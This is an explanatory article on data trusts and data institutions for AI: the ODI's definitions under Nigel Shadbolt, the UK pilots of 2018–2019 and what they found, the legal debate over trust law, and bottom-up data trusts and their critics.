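# Nigel Shadbolt on data trusts and data institutions for AI

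## What is a data trust, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A data trust is an arrangement in which people or organisations that hold data give an independent body the power to decide who may use it, and for what. In October 2018 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit organisation in London, defined it more formally in *Defining a data trust* as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". The British government was already using the term in its policy, for a proposed way of getting data to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), whose systems learn from examples and often need a great many. The term also had other meanings, some of which have little to do with legal trusts.

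Sir Nigel Shadbolt, the ODI's co-founder and executive chair, has researched AI since the late 1970s. In 2009, according to the ODI's *Sir Nigel Shadbolt*, the Prime Minister appointed him and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, to advise on access to public sector information. Their work led to data.gov.uk, where anyone can find tens of thousands of public datasets, and in 2012 they founded the ODI. The institute's early texts on data trusts are credited to the ODI itself or to Jack Hardinges, then one of its policy advisers. They are good evidence of what the ODI thought under Shadbolt's chairmanship, but only indirect evidence of his own views.

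### Why not simply publish the data?

Data.gov.uk published non-personal government data, which the state could release without exposing anyone. Much other data can't be published as safely. The ODI places data on a scale from closed through shared to open, which it calls the data spectrum (*The Data Spectrum*, 2020). A dataset's place on the scale depends on who has permission to use it, not on its size or who holds it.

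The ODI's *Understanding our rights to access data* defines closed, shared and open data. Closed data, such as a firm's sales reports, stays inside one organisation. Shared data goes to certain people for stated purposes, such as medical researchers under a data sharing agreement. Open data, such as a bus timetable, carries a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose.

That licence makes open publication unsuitable for sensitive data. A hospital that put its patients' scans online under an open licence could not stop an insurer from using them, and a retailer that published its sales figures would also be giving them to its rivals. The UK government accepted in its *AI Sector Deal*, a 2018 agreement with the AI industry, that some of the most valuable data can never be open because it contains personal, commercially sensitive or nationally critical information.

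Removing names from a dataset only partly protects the people in it. Olivier Thereaux, then the ODI's head of technology, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October 2017 that methods of removing identities are fairly good, but that anonymity is "transient" because AI makes it easy to work out again who the people in a dataset are (*Collated Oral Evidence Volume*). A data holder can add random noise to hide them, but in some circumstances this takes so much noise that the data is no longer useful.

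### A worked example

Suppose six hospitals each hold 50 scans of a rare lung disease, and a model needs 250 scans to detect the disease reliably. No hospital can train the model alone, but any five could together. Yet none will give its scans to the others, because a hospital that releases scans takes the blame if they leak, while all six benefit from a good model, including one that shared nothing. The hospitals could sign contracts with each other, but they would need fifteen, one for each pair, plus six more for every outside developer.

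Suppose they appoint a steward instead. In *Data trusts in 2020*, Hardinges describes data stewardship as collecting, maintaining and sharing data, and in particular deciding who has access, under what conditions and to whose benefit. Collecting and maintaining the scans would be fairly routine work, such as agreeing on a file format, checking the diagnoses and setting a date for deletion. Decisions about access are harder. A university team might apply to build a detection tool, while an insurer wants to see which patients are likely to cost it money and a start-up offers a good price for exclusive use. The steward might admit the university, refuse the insurer because its purpose has nothing to do with treatment, and tell the start-up that it may have the scans on the same terms as everyone else. Hardinges expected data trusts to add a good deal of friction to data sharing, and thought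 a large part of the task was working out where that friction belongs.

A legal duty makes this steward a trustee. In an ordinary trust, a trustor gives an asset such as land or money to a trustee, who holds it for the benefit of a beneficiary. The ODI applied these three roles to data. The hospitals are the trustors, and they grant the trustees some of their rights to control the scans. The beneficiaries include the researchers and developers who get access, and the future patients who gain from what the developers make. The trustees must by law decide in the beneficiaries' best interests. Lawyers call this a fiduciary duty and treat it as the highest obligation that one party can owe another. The ODI's *What is a data trust* describes it as a duty of impartiality, prudence, transparency and undivided loyalty, so a trustee who owns shares in the start-up should not vote on its application.

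The start-up and the patients are both beneficiaries, but the start-up wants cheap and quick access, while the patients may prefer caution. No trustee can be fully loyal to both when they disagree. The patients also have no guaranteed say, because the hospitals set up the trust. (In a "bottom-up" data trust, which is a different design, people pool their own rights over data and a trustee exercises those rights for them.) So much depends on what the founders write down at the start. The ODI required a clear purpose, a legal structure that includes the three roles, some rights and duties over the data, a defined way of making decisions, an account of how the benefits are shared, and sustainable funding. It didn't require any particular technology, and it thought that public bodies, companies and charities could all contribute data.

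### How the term reached AI policy

The British government took up data trusts because it wanted an AI industry. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of BenevolentTech, wrote an independent review, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, which appeared on 15 October 2017. Hall and Pesenti (2017) made recommendations on data, skills, research and the adoption of AI. That December, Pesenti told the Lords committee that he would judge the country's progress by its talent, the economic output of its AI companies, and whether it was among the best places to get access to data.

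The review described data trusts as "a set of relationships underpinned by a repeatable framework" and expressly ruled out a "legal entity or institution", in a passage that Hardinges quoted in a July 2018 survey of the term. For the six hospitals, this would mean a standard agreement, with procedures attached, that they could sign and reuse for the next disease. It would spare them most of the bargaining over fifteen contracts, but it would not by itself give them a trustee, or anyone with a duty to put patients first.

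Kieron O'Hara, who had earlier written a book on privacy with Shadbolt, examined the proposal in more detail in *Data Trusts*. He describes a data trust as working within existing law and providing ethical, architectural and governance support for trustworthy data handling. It cannot make illegal data handling legal, so a hospital that has no right to share a scan would not gain that right by joining a trust.

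The Lords committee heard Thereaux sixteen days after the review came out. He agreed with Hall and Pesenti that access to data is a cornerstone of AI development, and he called data trusts "an interesting idea", but he was unsure whether they went far enough. He saw a market failure in which private companies did not make their data open enough for AI development. When the Bishop of Oxford asked what he would have instead of data trusts, Thereaux described the ODI's work with seven large pharmaceutical companies. These companies were usually secretive, but they were willing to share data on antimicrobial resistance because the threat to them was close to existential. On this view, companies first need an incentive to share data, and a trust is one of several mechanisms that can then make sharing safe.

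This is a serious reservation, and the ODI's own witness raised it. A data trust would give the six hospitals a safer way to share their scans, but it would do much less to give them a reason to share, so a hospital content to let the other five take the risk could still stay out. Thereaux also wanted access to be equitable as well as contractual. A contract between two parties serves only those two, and the next researcher who needs the same data has to negotiate a new one.

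Civil society groups had other worries. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, was suspicious of any plan to move data into a trust and then assure people it was safe. He said people would want to know what each small company meant to do with their data, and they would not learn this by consenting to the trust as a whole. Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International, a charity, added that information that is harmless now can do damage later. Both objections apply as much to a trust with real trustees as to the looser framework in the review, since in both someone other than the patient approves each use.

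Thereaux sympathised somewhat with people who felt they had lost control of their data. He called informed consent online "a joke", with a hundred pages of legal prose and a single box to tick. But he rejected the idea that people should own their data. A record of a phone call concerns the caller, the person who answers and the companies that carry the call, so it has no single natural owner. He preferred to speak of control, rights and responsibilities. Asked for one recommendation, he urged the peers to think of data as infrastructure, to which a country applies skills, standards and rules of access, and to stop comparing it to oil.

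The UK government published the AI Sector Deal on 26 April 2018 and has since withdrawn it. The deal promised up to £0.95 billion of support for the sector and created an Office for Artificial Intelligence to carry it out. The government committed only to "explore" data trusts with industry. It described them as mechanisms in which the parties have defined rights and responsibilities over shared data. Businesses would help develop them and suggest uses for publicly held data. This was close to Hall and Pesenti's idea of two or more organisations shaping an agreement to suit a common problem, and it included no trustee or fiduciary duty. Later in 2018, the government went further in its reply to the Lords committee. Computer Weekly reported that three public bodies, including the Office for AI, would now "work together to create data trusts".

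### Five meanings and the ODI's choice

It was unclear what they would create. When Hardinges surveyed the field that July, he found no consensus on what a data trust was, and he sorted the uses of the term into five categories.

| Meaning | What the six hospitals would have | An example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| A repeatable framework of terms and mechanisms | A standard agreement to sign and reuse | The Hall–Pesenti review |
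| A mutual organisation | A body that its members, most likely the patients, own and control by vote | Neil Lawrence's proposal that people pool their data and set conditions on its use |
| A legal structure | Trustees who owe a duty to the beneficiaries | Lilian Edwards's 2004 suggestion that trust law could govern personal data |
| A store of data | A secure shared database | The Kent Integrated Dataset, which links patient records from over 200 local health and care organisations |
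| Public oversight of access | An outside body that supervises whoever uses the scans | Rana Foroohar's idea of public supervision for companies that want personal data |

The categories overlap. Trūata, a venture of Mastercard and IBM that anonymises and analyses other companies' data, is a store built on a legal trust. Hardinges thought the repeatable framework differed from the other categories because it describes a way of making arrangements as much as the arrangements themselves.

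Three months later the ODI chose the legal structure, departing from the review that had made the term popular. It drew on Edwards, a legal scholar, who had argued in 2004 that a trust might offer a way round the question of what counts as consent, because people could give their data freely and the collectors would still owe them duties of care. A duty that a court can enforce protects a patient better than a promise in a template. But owners of wealth have long used trusts to avoid tax, and the ODI feared that companies would use data trusts to hide the profits they made from data or to escape data protection rules. The law firm Walkers had already proposed data trusts in Guernsey as a way to reduce such liabilities.

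In 2020 the ODI redefined a data trust as something that "provides independent, fiduciary stewardship of data", dropping the phrase "legal structure". Hardinges explained that the earlier definition had left the fiduciary duty implicit, though it was perhaps what set data trusts apart. He added that other legal forms could impose the duty as well as a trust could. He compared data trusts to the National Trust, which looks after land and houses for the British public and began in 1894 as a not-for-profit company.

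The new wording makes it easier to find examples. The ODI counts UK Biobank, which has looked after genetic data and samples from about half a million people since 2006, as a case of independent, fiduciary stewardship. UK Biobank is a charitable company whose directors act as charity trustees. The new wording also narrows the data trust to one type of data institution, which is an organisation of any legal form whose job is to look after data for others. Hardinges acknowledged that a data trust would be unnecessary or unsuitable in many situations.

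In October 2018, however, the ODI did not know what a data trust would cost to run, how its roles would fit those in data protection law, or how to close one down. By then it was working with the Office for AI and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and it used three pilots to look for answers.

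## What did the 2018–2019 pilots test, and what did they find?

The pilots tested whether organisations with a real data problem could design a data trust to solve it, but no pilot opened a trust. Between December 2018 and 31 March 2019, the ODI and its partners interviewed people who held or wanted the data, took legal advice, and considered how trustees might make decisions. Alex Blandford, who worked on the pilots at the ODI, thought of them as "alphas that test out an idea", meaning early versions meant to find out what people need.

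The Office for AI funded pilots on the illegal wildlife trade and on food waste, and Innovate UK funded one on city services in Greenwich, according to the ODI (2019). Planned spending was more than £700,000, according to the UK Government's press release of 31 January 2019, *Digital revolution to use the power of data*. The ODI and the government had drawn up a long list of candidates the previous summer by asking around their networks. According to minutes of the ODI's *Data Trust Exploration Group* (2019), they wanted a mix of local, national and international cases, of personal and non-personal data, and of public, private and charitable data holders. They also favoured groups that were keen to take part and able to build on the results. Choosing keen groups was sensible for a first trial, but it makes the pilots weak evidence of how a less willing supermarket or council would respond.

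The Data Trust Exploration Group was the pilots' outside reference group. The ODI chose its 15 members from 60 applicants. The members included staff from the European Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The group met online four times between January and April 2019, and attendance fell from twelve or thirteen people at each of the first two meetings to seven or eight at each of the last two. Members were uneasy about using data trusts for personal data. The group was not wholly independent, since the ODI's chief executive co-chaired it and the Office for AI had a seat.

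Jeni Tennison, the ODI's chief executive, spoke for the institute when the pilots began and again when it published the findings. Neither announcement includes a statement from Shadbolt, and the January press release mentions him only as the institute's co-founder.

### Wildlife images and sounds

WILDLABS is an online community for conservation technology, founded by the World Wildlife Fund and five other organisations. Its staff suggested two uses for a data trust. The first was to help border officers, who can't recognise every protected animal or every product made from one. A phone app could help them if its developer had enough labelled pictures to train it. Shipping invoices might help too. Researchers and charities hold many such pictures, in places as far apart as Peru and Mongolia. The second was to help train cameras and microphones in the field to detect gunshots, chainsaws or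 illegal fishing boats and alert rangers immediately.

Here trustees would have had to settle a conflict between academics, who had collected much of the data for research, and developers, who wanted it for products. Some of the data was also dangerous if misused, since a picture that helps rangers find a rhino could also help poachers find it.

The ODI and WILDLABS interviewed 18 people about these ideas. *WILDLABS TECH HUB* (De Silva and Maxwell, 2020) lists the UK Border Force's animal team at Heathrow, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the organisations that took part. Maxwell ran the WILDLABS programme, so this is a participant's account. Mark Bunting, a policy consultant, and Suzannah Lansdell, of the public participation charity Involve, then studied the interviews from all three pilots for the ODI. They report in *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* (2019) that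 people in conservation generally liked the idea of a trust but agreed less about its purpose. Many pictures also had wrong or inconsistent labels, and checking them could become one of the trust's larger costs.

Cloud companies could already host the sounds and field images as open data free of charge. This was simpler than a trust, and it was unclear what a trust would add. For the border images, Bunting and Lansdell proposed that a working group of core partners consult widely and settle on a purpose. The trustees would then need considerable discretion, because the providers were too many and too scattered to approve every request, but providers could still see and influence the trustees' decisions. One interviewee expected that general rules would always leave grey areas, where someone who understood both the data and its purpose would have to "make the call".

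The UK Government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) says of this pilot that "we trained algorithms" to identify illegal animal products from shared images. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the same document says the research covered only the first stages of a trust's life, and De Silva and Maxwell wrote in 2020 that the partners were still seeking money to share data for training.

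### Food waste

WRAP, a non-profit that promotes the sustainable use of resources, wanted better figures on how much food goes to waste in supply chains and where it ends up. Manufacturers and retailers hold that information. The UK Government estimated that 100,000 tonnes of their edible, readily available food, enough for 250 million meals, goes uneaten in the UK each year. Better figures could help regulators make decisions and companies save money. The immediate aim was to measure waste, not to train a model. The ODI also hoped to design a legal and governance structure that other countries could copy.

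A trust would have had to improve on what WRAP already did. Companies were sharing data with WRAP voluntarily because they trusted it to keep their figures secure, and in return existing schemes showed them how they compared with their peers. The researchers saw a further opportunity in sales data, but companies regard sales figures as highly sensitive. One person in the industry thought a trust could make voluntary agreements easier to set up, but added, "Whether it would materially change the outcomes I don't know".

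Some data providers in the pilots expected a veto over who could use their data and for what. The ODI's food waste team looked at TeX, a "contract club" from the savings industry, as a less rigid precedent. Changing its rules requires a majority of the voting members in each group the change affects, so no single firm can force a change through or block it. Bunting and Lansdell also mention advisory groups, which let a board consult each part of an industry without giving every part a seat. WRAP already had such working groups.

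The pilot found that a trust might have some value, but the evidence did not show that the benefits would outweigh the costs and risks. The ODI admitted that "not enough data holders could spare time" for the work (quoted in Tech Monitor, 2019). The outcome bears out the doubt that Thereaux raised with the Lords committee in 2017. The food companies already had a safe way to share some of their data, and a trust gave them little new reason to share more.

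### Parking spaces and heating in Greenwich

The Greenwich pilot was already under way when the government announced the other two. The Royal Borough of Greenwich and the Greater London Authority had sensors in the streets and in a council-owned block of flats, and private firms held related data. The pilot looked at combining records of coach parking, charging points and spaces for electric car clubs to make cleaner transport more attractive. Developers could use these records to build services that direct drivers to an available charger. In the flats, sensors monitored and helped control a communal heating system to save energy.

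Some of this data was harmless, since a charging point's record need not identify the driver, but a heating record can suggest when a family is out. Involve's *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data?* (2019) describes a workshop where Involve staff asked Londoners about their hopes and fears for a trust that collected data from heat sensors in homes and from parking sensors. Participants saw some benefit in sharing data about movement but worried about tracking and surveillance. They also resisted commercial use beyond the trust's purpose. One participant said "Don't sell it to anyone" and asked that the data go towards "improving things". Because this was a single workshop, it doesn't show how common these worries are.

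These worries put the trust in a difficult position, because the most valuable movement data follows individuals, which the public was least likely to accept. Data without identities is safer but less useful. Bunting and Lansdell thought most trusts would defeat their own purpose by ruling out commercial use altogether, because a company's willingness to pay is often a good sign that a use is valuable. They suggested that each trust instead have a policy on who shares in the value, with trustees defending people too dispersed to bargain for themselves.

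They recommended that senior officials in Greenwich and at the Greater London Authority draft an overall purpose and test it with the public, perhaps with an independent facilitator to keep the largest organisations from dominating. They considered a simple majority vote unsuitable because it could override the council's priorities or the residents' rights. They also noticed that discussions in this pilot often turned to sensors, storage and security before anyone had settled what the data was for. The ODI used the results to recommend next steps towards a data trust for London, and Theo Blackwell, the city's chief digital officer, called the work "a practical start".

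### When is a data trust worth its cost?

In April 2019 the ODI reported "huge demand" to explore data trusts from public bodies, companies and charities around the world. Exploring a data trust takes an organisation only a few meetings, whereas joining one means giving up some control of its data. The food waste pilot suggests that some organisations were not interested enough even to meet. Hardinges wrote in 2020 that much of the demand so far had been "top down", consisting of high-level proposals for solving large problems. He wanted to know whether people who already contributed data to other bodies felt they needed a fiduciary.

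The ODI concluded that a trust is suitable when the parties' interests conflict or when several of them hold commercially sensitive data. Bunting and Lansdell write that a data-sharing agreement is enough if everyone involved has the same incentives. Trusts may be most valuable when there are many providers, many possible uses and different views about which uses are acceptable.

Vetoes work badly in such cases because each one adds another chance of refusal. Suppose each provider would independently refuse one request in ten. If six hospitals each have a veto, about 53% of requests succeed (0.9⁶). With sixty conservation groups, fewer than one in 500 succeed. Trustees who can decide on everyone's behalf avoid this problem, but providers then need some assurance that the trustees will decide fairly. Bunting and Lansdell proposed judging the decision-making process by whether it represents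 everyone's interests, obliges the trustees to consider them and shows how they did so, as well as by its speed, cost and capacity to grow.

Leaving a trust raises similar difficulties. A provider may want the right to withdraw its data at short notice, but a developer may have built a service that depends on that data. Interviewees suggested requiring a provider to have a valid reason to leave or the agreement of most of the others, or letting an independent arbitrator decide.

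Most interviewees pictured a data trust as a fairly traditional organisation, which would have to pay for an office and staff, including technical experts, sector specialists and account managers for the partners. One estimated that a trust would need one account manager for every ten partners, which would mean six for sixty conservation groups. Public consultation adds the cost of facilitators, venues and sometimes payments to participants. Bunting and Lansdell argued that neglecting consultation could cost more, and cited inBloom, a $100 million project to share American education data that closed after barely a year because it had failed to win enough support. They did not estimate the running costs of any of the three trusts, and they called for a cost-benefit analysis before one opened.

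The ODI thought that governments or charitable foundations might sometimes have to fund data trusts for problems such as climate change, or that governments might require them. It also said that trusts give individuals and small organisations more influence over data than they would have dealing with a large organisation directly. This is a prediction based on the duties trustees should have, because the pilots had no trustees to observe. The ODI divides a trust's life into scoping, co-design, launch, operation, evaluation and retirement. The pilots covered only the first two stages, so they didn't show how trustees would refuse an application, deal with a leak or cope with a shortage of money. Bunting and Lansdell found that even the scoping and co-design were unfinished, because all three groups needed more discussion to settle their purpose.

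The ODI also commissioned London Economics to examine the economic case for data trusts. *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute's work on data trusts* (2019) bases the argument for government support on productivity and on the development of AI and other innovation that relies on data. It considers the market failures and frictions that keep data apart, and how trusts might reduce them. Such failures are a reason to spend public money, but they could equally justify a cheaper remedy than a trust. The pilots also had no running trust whose costs and benefits the economists could measure. A lack of evidence for the business case was one of the barriers to data sharing identified in the interviews.

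### Why not use an ordinary legal trust?

The pilots also changed the ODI's view of what a data trust is in law. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2019) led the legal work on the wildlife and food waste pilots, and BPE Solicitors led it on the Greenwich pilot. Chris Reed, an academic lawyer at Queen Mary University of London, challenged their findings and combined them. They jointly advised that trust law was an "inappropriate" way to impose a trustee's duties on whoever looks after data.

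The main reason is that, according to the legal advice Hardinges describes, data cannot be the property of a trust under existing law. A hospital could let someone else control access to its scans, but it could not put them into a trust as it could a building. Bunting and Lansdell add that the person who sets up an ordinary trust normally sets the limits on what the trustee may do. Data trustees would instead have to balance the interests of providers, users and the public, and the providers' wishes might not prevail.

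The ODI therefore announced that "Data trusts are not legal trusts", six months after modelling its definition of a data trust on them. Data trusts would instead rely largely on contracts. One agreement would set out what data each hospital supplies and when it may withdraw, and another what each researcher may do with the data. Someone has to sign these agreements and answer for any breach. Generally, the more responsibility and liability a data trust takes on, the more likely it is to need a separate legal identity, which in the UK would probably mean some form of company. Company directors owe their duties to the company, so the founders would have to write any duty to patients or researchers into its constitution or its contracts.

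Pinsent Masons reported that the ODI recommended more work on corporate structures, including some that could operate in several countries. The ODI did not settle on one type of company. It also drew on existing bodies loosely called trusts, such as Britain's more than 100 trust ports, which independent boards run for the benefit of everyone with a stake in the port.

Tech Monitor summarised four further obstacles from the legal report that face any form of data trust. Sharing personal data needs a fresh legal justification unless people agreed to that purpose when they gave the data. A third party may sue if the trust reveals that party's confidential information. The trust may need licences from owners of intellectual property, and a data provider's existing contracts may forbid it to share. Competition law is another obstacle, especially when rivals such as supermarkets pool their sales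 figures.

Some legal scholars disagreed with the advice on trust law. In October 2019 Ben McFarlane, a law professor, suggested that people's rights over data could be the property of a trust even if the data itself could not. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence made a similar argument for bottom-up data trusts. The suggestion works best for personal data, because data protection law gives patients rights that a trustee could exercise but gives a supermarket no such rights over its waste figures. Hardinges replied that the ODI could carry on without resolving the question.

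### What became of the pilots?

The wildlife pilot had the clearest plans for a next stage. In April 2019 Tennison said it was one of the pilots that deserved more funding, and Maxwell hoped to establish a trust for sharing intelligence and AI methods. In 2020 the partners were still looking for the money, but they had won support from the UK Space Agency for a different conservation technology project.

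There is less evidence of what happened in the food waste and Greenwich pilots. When people asked the ODI in 2020 for an example of a working data trust, Hardinges named UK Biobank and several organisations with similar arrangements. He described the three pilots as the ODI's "own first attempts to experiment with data trusts" and did not list any of them among existing trusts. Tennison had already called for research into cooperatives and other models that might sometimes suit people better, and the ODI went on to study data institutions more broadly.

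Working examples were still hard to find in 2021. The ODI and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, surveyed the field that autumn for the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments. Forty-five people replied; some ran data trusts or similar projects, and others only studied them. Their *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) uses a definition closer to the bottom-up data trust than to the ODI's pilots. Under this definition, a data trust lets its members negotiate terms of use together, with strong safeguards against misuse.

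Respondents were optimistic about data trusts, although interest was concentrated in Europe and North America. The Aapti Institute and ODI concluded that many projects performed some of a data trust's functions, but that performing all of them "remains a challenge". There were few replies, and many came from people committed to the field, so the optimism is weaker evidence than the shortage of complete examples. Several projects had found ways to give people a say over their data without meeting the definition of a data trust. One was Driver's Seat, a driver-owned cooperative that analyses its members' data to help them improve their performance.

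## Why does Shadbolt argue for governed access, and what do critics answer?

Shadbolt gave his clearest endorsement of data trusts, a brief one, in November 2019, seven months after the ODI reported on its pilots. He wrote in the technology publication NS Tech that they "could be game changers, especially for the private sector". He thought they could reduce some of the practical and ethical risks of sharing data. The food waste pilot, for which too few companies had found time, gave little support to that hope.

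Since then he has argued more generally for access to data under suitable conditions, and a data trust is only one way to provide that. He did not mention data trusts in a 2022 newspaper article on the subject or in his evidence to MPs in February 2023. When the Open Data Institute summarised that evidence, it added a suggestion he had not made to the committee, that new kinds of data institution might help to oversee AI companies.

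### Shadbolt's case for access

Shadbolt starts from the premise that AI cannot work without data. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2023 that data is the "feedstock" of algorithms, so the country needs a data ecosystem it can trust. In an undated interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, he also said that ablation studies show how important very high-quality data is. In these studies, researchers remove one type of source from the data and see how the system's behaviour changes.

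In 2021, the Aapti Institute and ODI came close to saying that whoever controls data controls AI when they wrote that decisions about who shares data, and on what conditions, will shape how AI develops. Shadbolt's account is more qualified. He told MPs that an AI company's "secret sauce" owes as much to its hardware as to its algorithms and data, and he worried that university researchers had no dependable access to computing power. A university that obtained every dataset it asked for might still be unable to train a large model. Better access to data would therefore reduce only part of a company's control over AI.

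He also argues that openness helps people to find bias. He told the MPs that whoever collects data has a purpose, which affects what the data leaves out. He mentioned Caroline Criado-Perez's book *Invisible Women*, whose examples include car safety data that skews outcomes against women. He also said that half the input to PaLM, a Google language model, came from social media. Anyone who knows this can ask whose opinions and habits of speech the model has picked up. But knowing about a bias does not remove it. Wendy Hall, who gave evidence with Shadbolt, said that nobody could go back and clean up all the bias in the health system. The MP Dawn Butler objected that this bias led to a disproportionate number of deaths, and Hall replied that cleaning it up needed a process, with humans involved in any decision.

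Shadbolt (2022), in *We need more data collection*, an article for the Independent, wrote that the key to privacy and public trust is "not secrecy, but transparency" about how companies aggregate, anonymise and encrypt data. The data itself can stay closed. A hospital, for example, can publish its method of removing names without publishing any records. His 2019 article cites a YouGov survey for the ODI in which 87% of the public thought it important that organisations use personal data ethically, but only 31% trusted the government and 5% trusted social media companies. The survey does not show that more transparency would increase trust.

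His third argument is that shared resources lead to innovation. He told MPs that Google built its first search engine by harvesting the links people had put on their web pages. Each link was a human judgement that another page was worth visiting, and Google could use them all because they were public. He also mentioned Hugging Face, a company that collects AI models and makes them available for others to build on. In the 2022 article he cited Transport for London, which supplies open data to more than 13,000 developers. Deloitte put the benefit to the city's economy at up to £130 million a year. But transport data is an easy case, because timetables don't identify passengers and a public transport authority has little to fear from rivals.

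The argument becomes more controversial when he applies it to private companies that collect data about people. "Companies may steward data," he wrote in a 2022 article, but they should not assume they own it or have a monopoly on what they gather about us. He wanted private collectors to adopt the openness that public bodies had come to accept. Three months later the MP Stephen Metcalfe read part of the article to him and asked how this was going, and Shadbolt replied that it was "mixed".

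### Where he limits openness

Shadbolt told Metcalfe that he was not "an open data revolutionary", because data ranges from the personal and sensitive to what anyone could safely use. In a pandemic-era interview with Thought Economics, he responded to the objection that a public map of telephone masts would help people who want to blow them up. He said that such people could find the masts anyway, and that the map's value outweighed an unlikely harm. The same test gives a different result for medical records, which are hard to get elsewhere and can do serious damage if they leak.

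For records of that kind he recommended a trusted research environment, a secure system in which approved researchers analyse data without taking it away. His example was OpenSAFELY, run by Ben Goldacre, which works on NHS patient data. Researchers' analyses run behind a firewall, where the records stay, and only suitably anonymised results come out. The six hospitals in the earlier example could keep their scans in such a system, but the steward would still have to decide who may run an analysis and for what purpose.

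Shadbolt also does not think that accountability requires a company to publish its trade secrets. He suggested that a developer could describe how its algorithm works without revealing how it has optimised it, or could show that the system meets a set of benchmarks. Software that reads lung scans, for example, might have to reach a certain accuracy on scans from several hospitals. This would protect the company's code, but a benchmark only measures performance on the cases in it, and patients could not learn from a good score whose scans the company had used.

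### Whom should a trustee serve?

Shadbolt and the ODI mostly ask how to get useful data out of organisations that keep it to themselves. In their 2019 article *Bottom-up data Trusts*, the legal scholar Delacroix and the computer scientist Lawrence ask how people can gain some power over organisations that already have their data. People "leak" data all day as they shop, travel and sleep. Each fact may be trivial, but together these facts let a company judge people and predict and influence what they do. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives individuals some rights against such companies, but using those rights takes time and knowledge, and one person's request makes little difference to a large company.

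Delacroix and Lawrence, like Thereaux, don't think people should own their data. They compare personal data to a river, where people along the bank have rights to the water but must respect the rights of those downstream. In *AI and Data Trusts*, notes for a talk, Lawrence adds that someone who shares their genome also reveals something about their children's.

They propose instead that people pool their rights. Suppose 10,000 users of a fitness app join a trust. Alone, each user can accept the app's terms or stop using it. The trustee can offer the company something more valuable, such as permission to use all 10,000 records for heart disease research, provided that it sells none of the data to insurers. If the company refuses, the trustee can exercise the members' legal rights together, for instance by asking it to delete their records where the law allows this. Members who dislike the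 trustee's decisions can move to another trust.

This design avoids a difficulty in the ODI's 2018 model, in which a trustee owed loyalty both to patients and to the start-ups that wanted their scans. In a bottom-up trust, the people who contribute the rights are largely the people who benefit, and the company is the other party in the negotiation. Members may still disagree with each other, so Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also stresses an "ecology of trusts" that people can choose between and defect to, though they have this choice only where there is more than one trust.

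The ODI mostly accepted this criticism. In 2021 a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, co-chaired by Jeni Tennison, agreed that "bottom-up" engagement was a distinctive feature of data trusts, and it brought in the Aapti Institute and ODI to develop the idea. In their survey that year, the two institutes described "data fearing" as a counterpart to data hoarding: people worried about misuse avoid a service or withdraw their consent, and useful data becomes unavailable. If they are right, a trust that gives people more power may also produce more data for researchers, and the two aims conflict less than they seem to.

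The bottom-up model is of little use for data that describes no one, such as supermarkets' waste figures, and it depends on the law. A January 2021 workshop held by the Cambridge-based Data Trusts Initiative concluded that people must first have data rights that a trustee can hold, and that these rights differ between countries. A trustee also can't bargain effectively for members if nobody will enforce their rights. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data governance by disability communities, raises the concern that data trusts may reinforce inequalities of power where data protection authorities are short of resources.

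### What did the bottom-up pilots achieve?

The Data Trusts Initiative supported three pilots, announced in 2022. The best documented is the General Practice Data Trust, led by Sarah Devaney, a health lawyer at the University of Manchester. It grew out of a failure of public trust in 2021, when NHS Digital planned to collect GP records in England automatically unless patients opted out. Devaney (2023) reports that more than a million people opted out in a month, bringing the total withholding NHS data to three million, and the plan was put on hold. Opt-out rates ranged from 4% in the North East and Yorkshire to 7% in London, and people in their thirties were the most likely to opt out. Research on the remaining records could therefore give a distorted picture of the population's health.

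Devaney's team used surveys, interviews and focus groups to ask people why they had opted out and whether a data trust would change their minds. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, which presents the findings, argues that a charitable incorporated organisation, a relatively new legal form for charities, could run a GP data trust and address patients' concerns. The argument is conceptual, because participants discussed a trust but did not hand their records to one. Some who liked the idea might still have hesitated when asked to sign.

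The Born in Scotland Data Trust worked alongside a pilot study of children from birth, with funding from 2021 to 2025. In *Data Trusts for Health Research*, Bell (2025) lists findings on what participants wanted from data governance, compared with a similar Australian study, and on how data trustees might become a profession. The project also looked at how to involve children, which is a problem because the model relies on choice and a baby cannot choose a trust. The third pilot was in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon. According to Gardner (2022), its organisers hoped to improve the community's ability to use and share data for local benefit, but it is unclear how far they got.

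The GP and Scottish pilots provided information about what people want and how a trust might be set up, but they did not test the bottom-up model's central claim, that a trustee can get better terms from a powerful company than individuals can.

Some artists have gone further in practice. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that dates from 2023, when a gallery closed and gave its artists back what it had held. Each studio keeps its own archive, and the others hold linked copies in case of loss. Members vote every quarter on stewardship and share a commission on sales every year. Such creative communities have settled who holds the files and who gets paid, and in several cases have agreed on consent to AI training, but they are still negotiating who governs the resulting model. This limits what a member can achieve by leaving, because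 withdrawing a picture from the archive does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

### Does openness help the companies that hoard?

AI developers can scrape open web pages, using software to collect them in bulk. Much of the public training data for language models comes from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), has no filter for copyright, personal information or quality. A company can take all of this, combine it with its own private data, and publish neither the mixture nor the model. Openness then gives the company more material, while its rivals gain nothing from its private data. Shadbolt's own example of Google supports this objection as well as his case, because people shared their links openly for everyone and a private company built a dominant business on them.

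At the 2023 hearing, Hall made the related complaint that ChatGPT's training on "the entire internet" was compromising people's intellectual property, and she thought existing laws could deal with it. The courts have since only partly supported her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that a federal court in California held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. A British court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Publishers who rely on copyright to keep scrapers out are therefore taking a risk.

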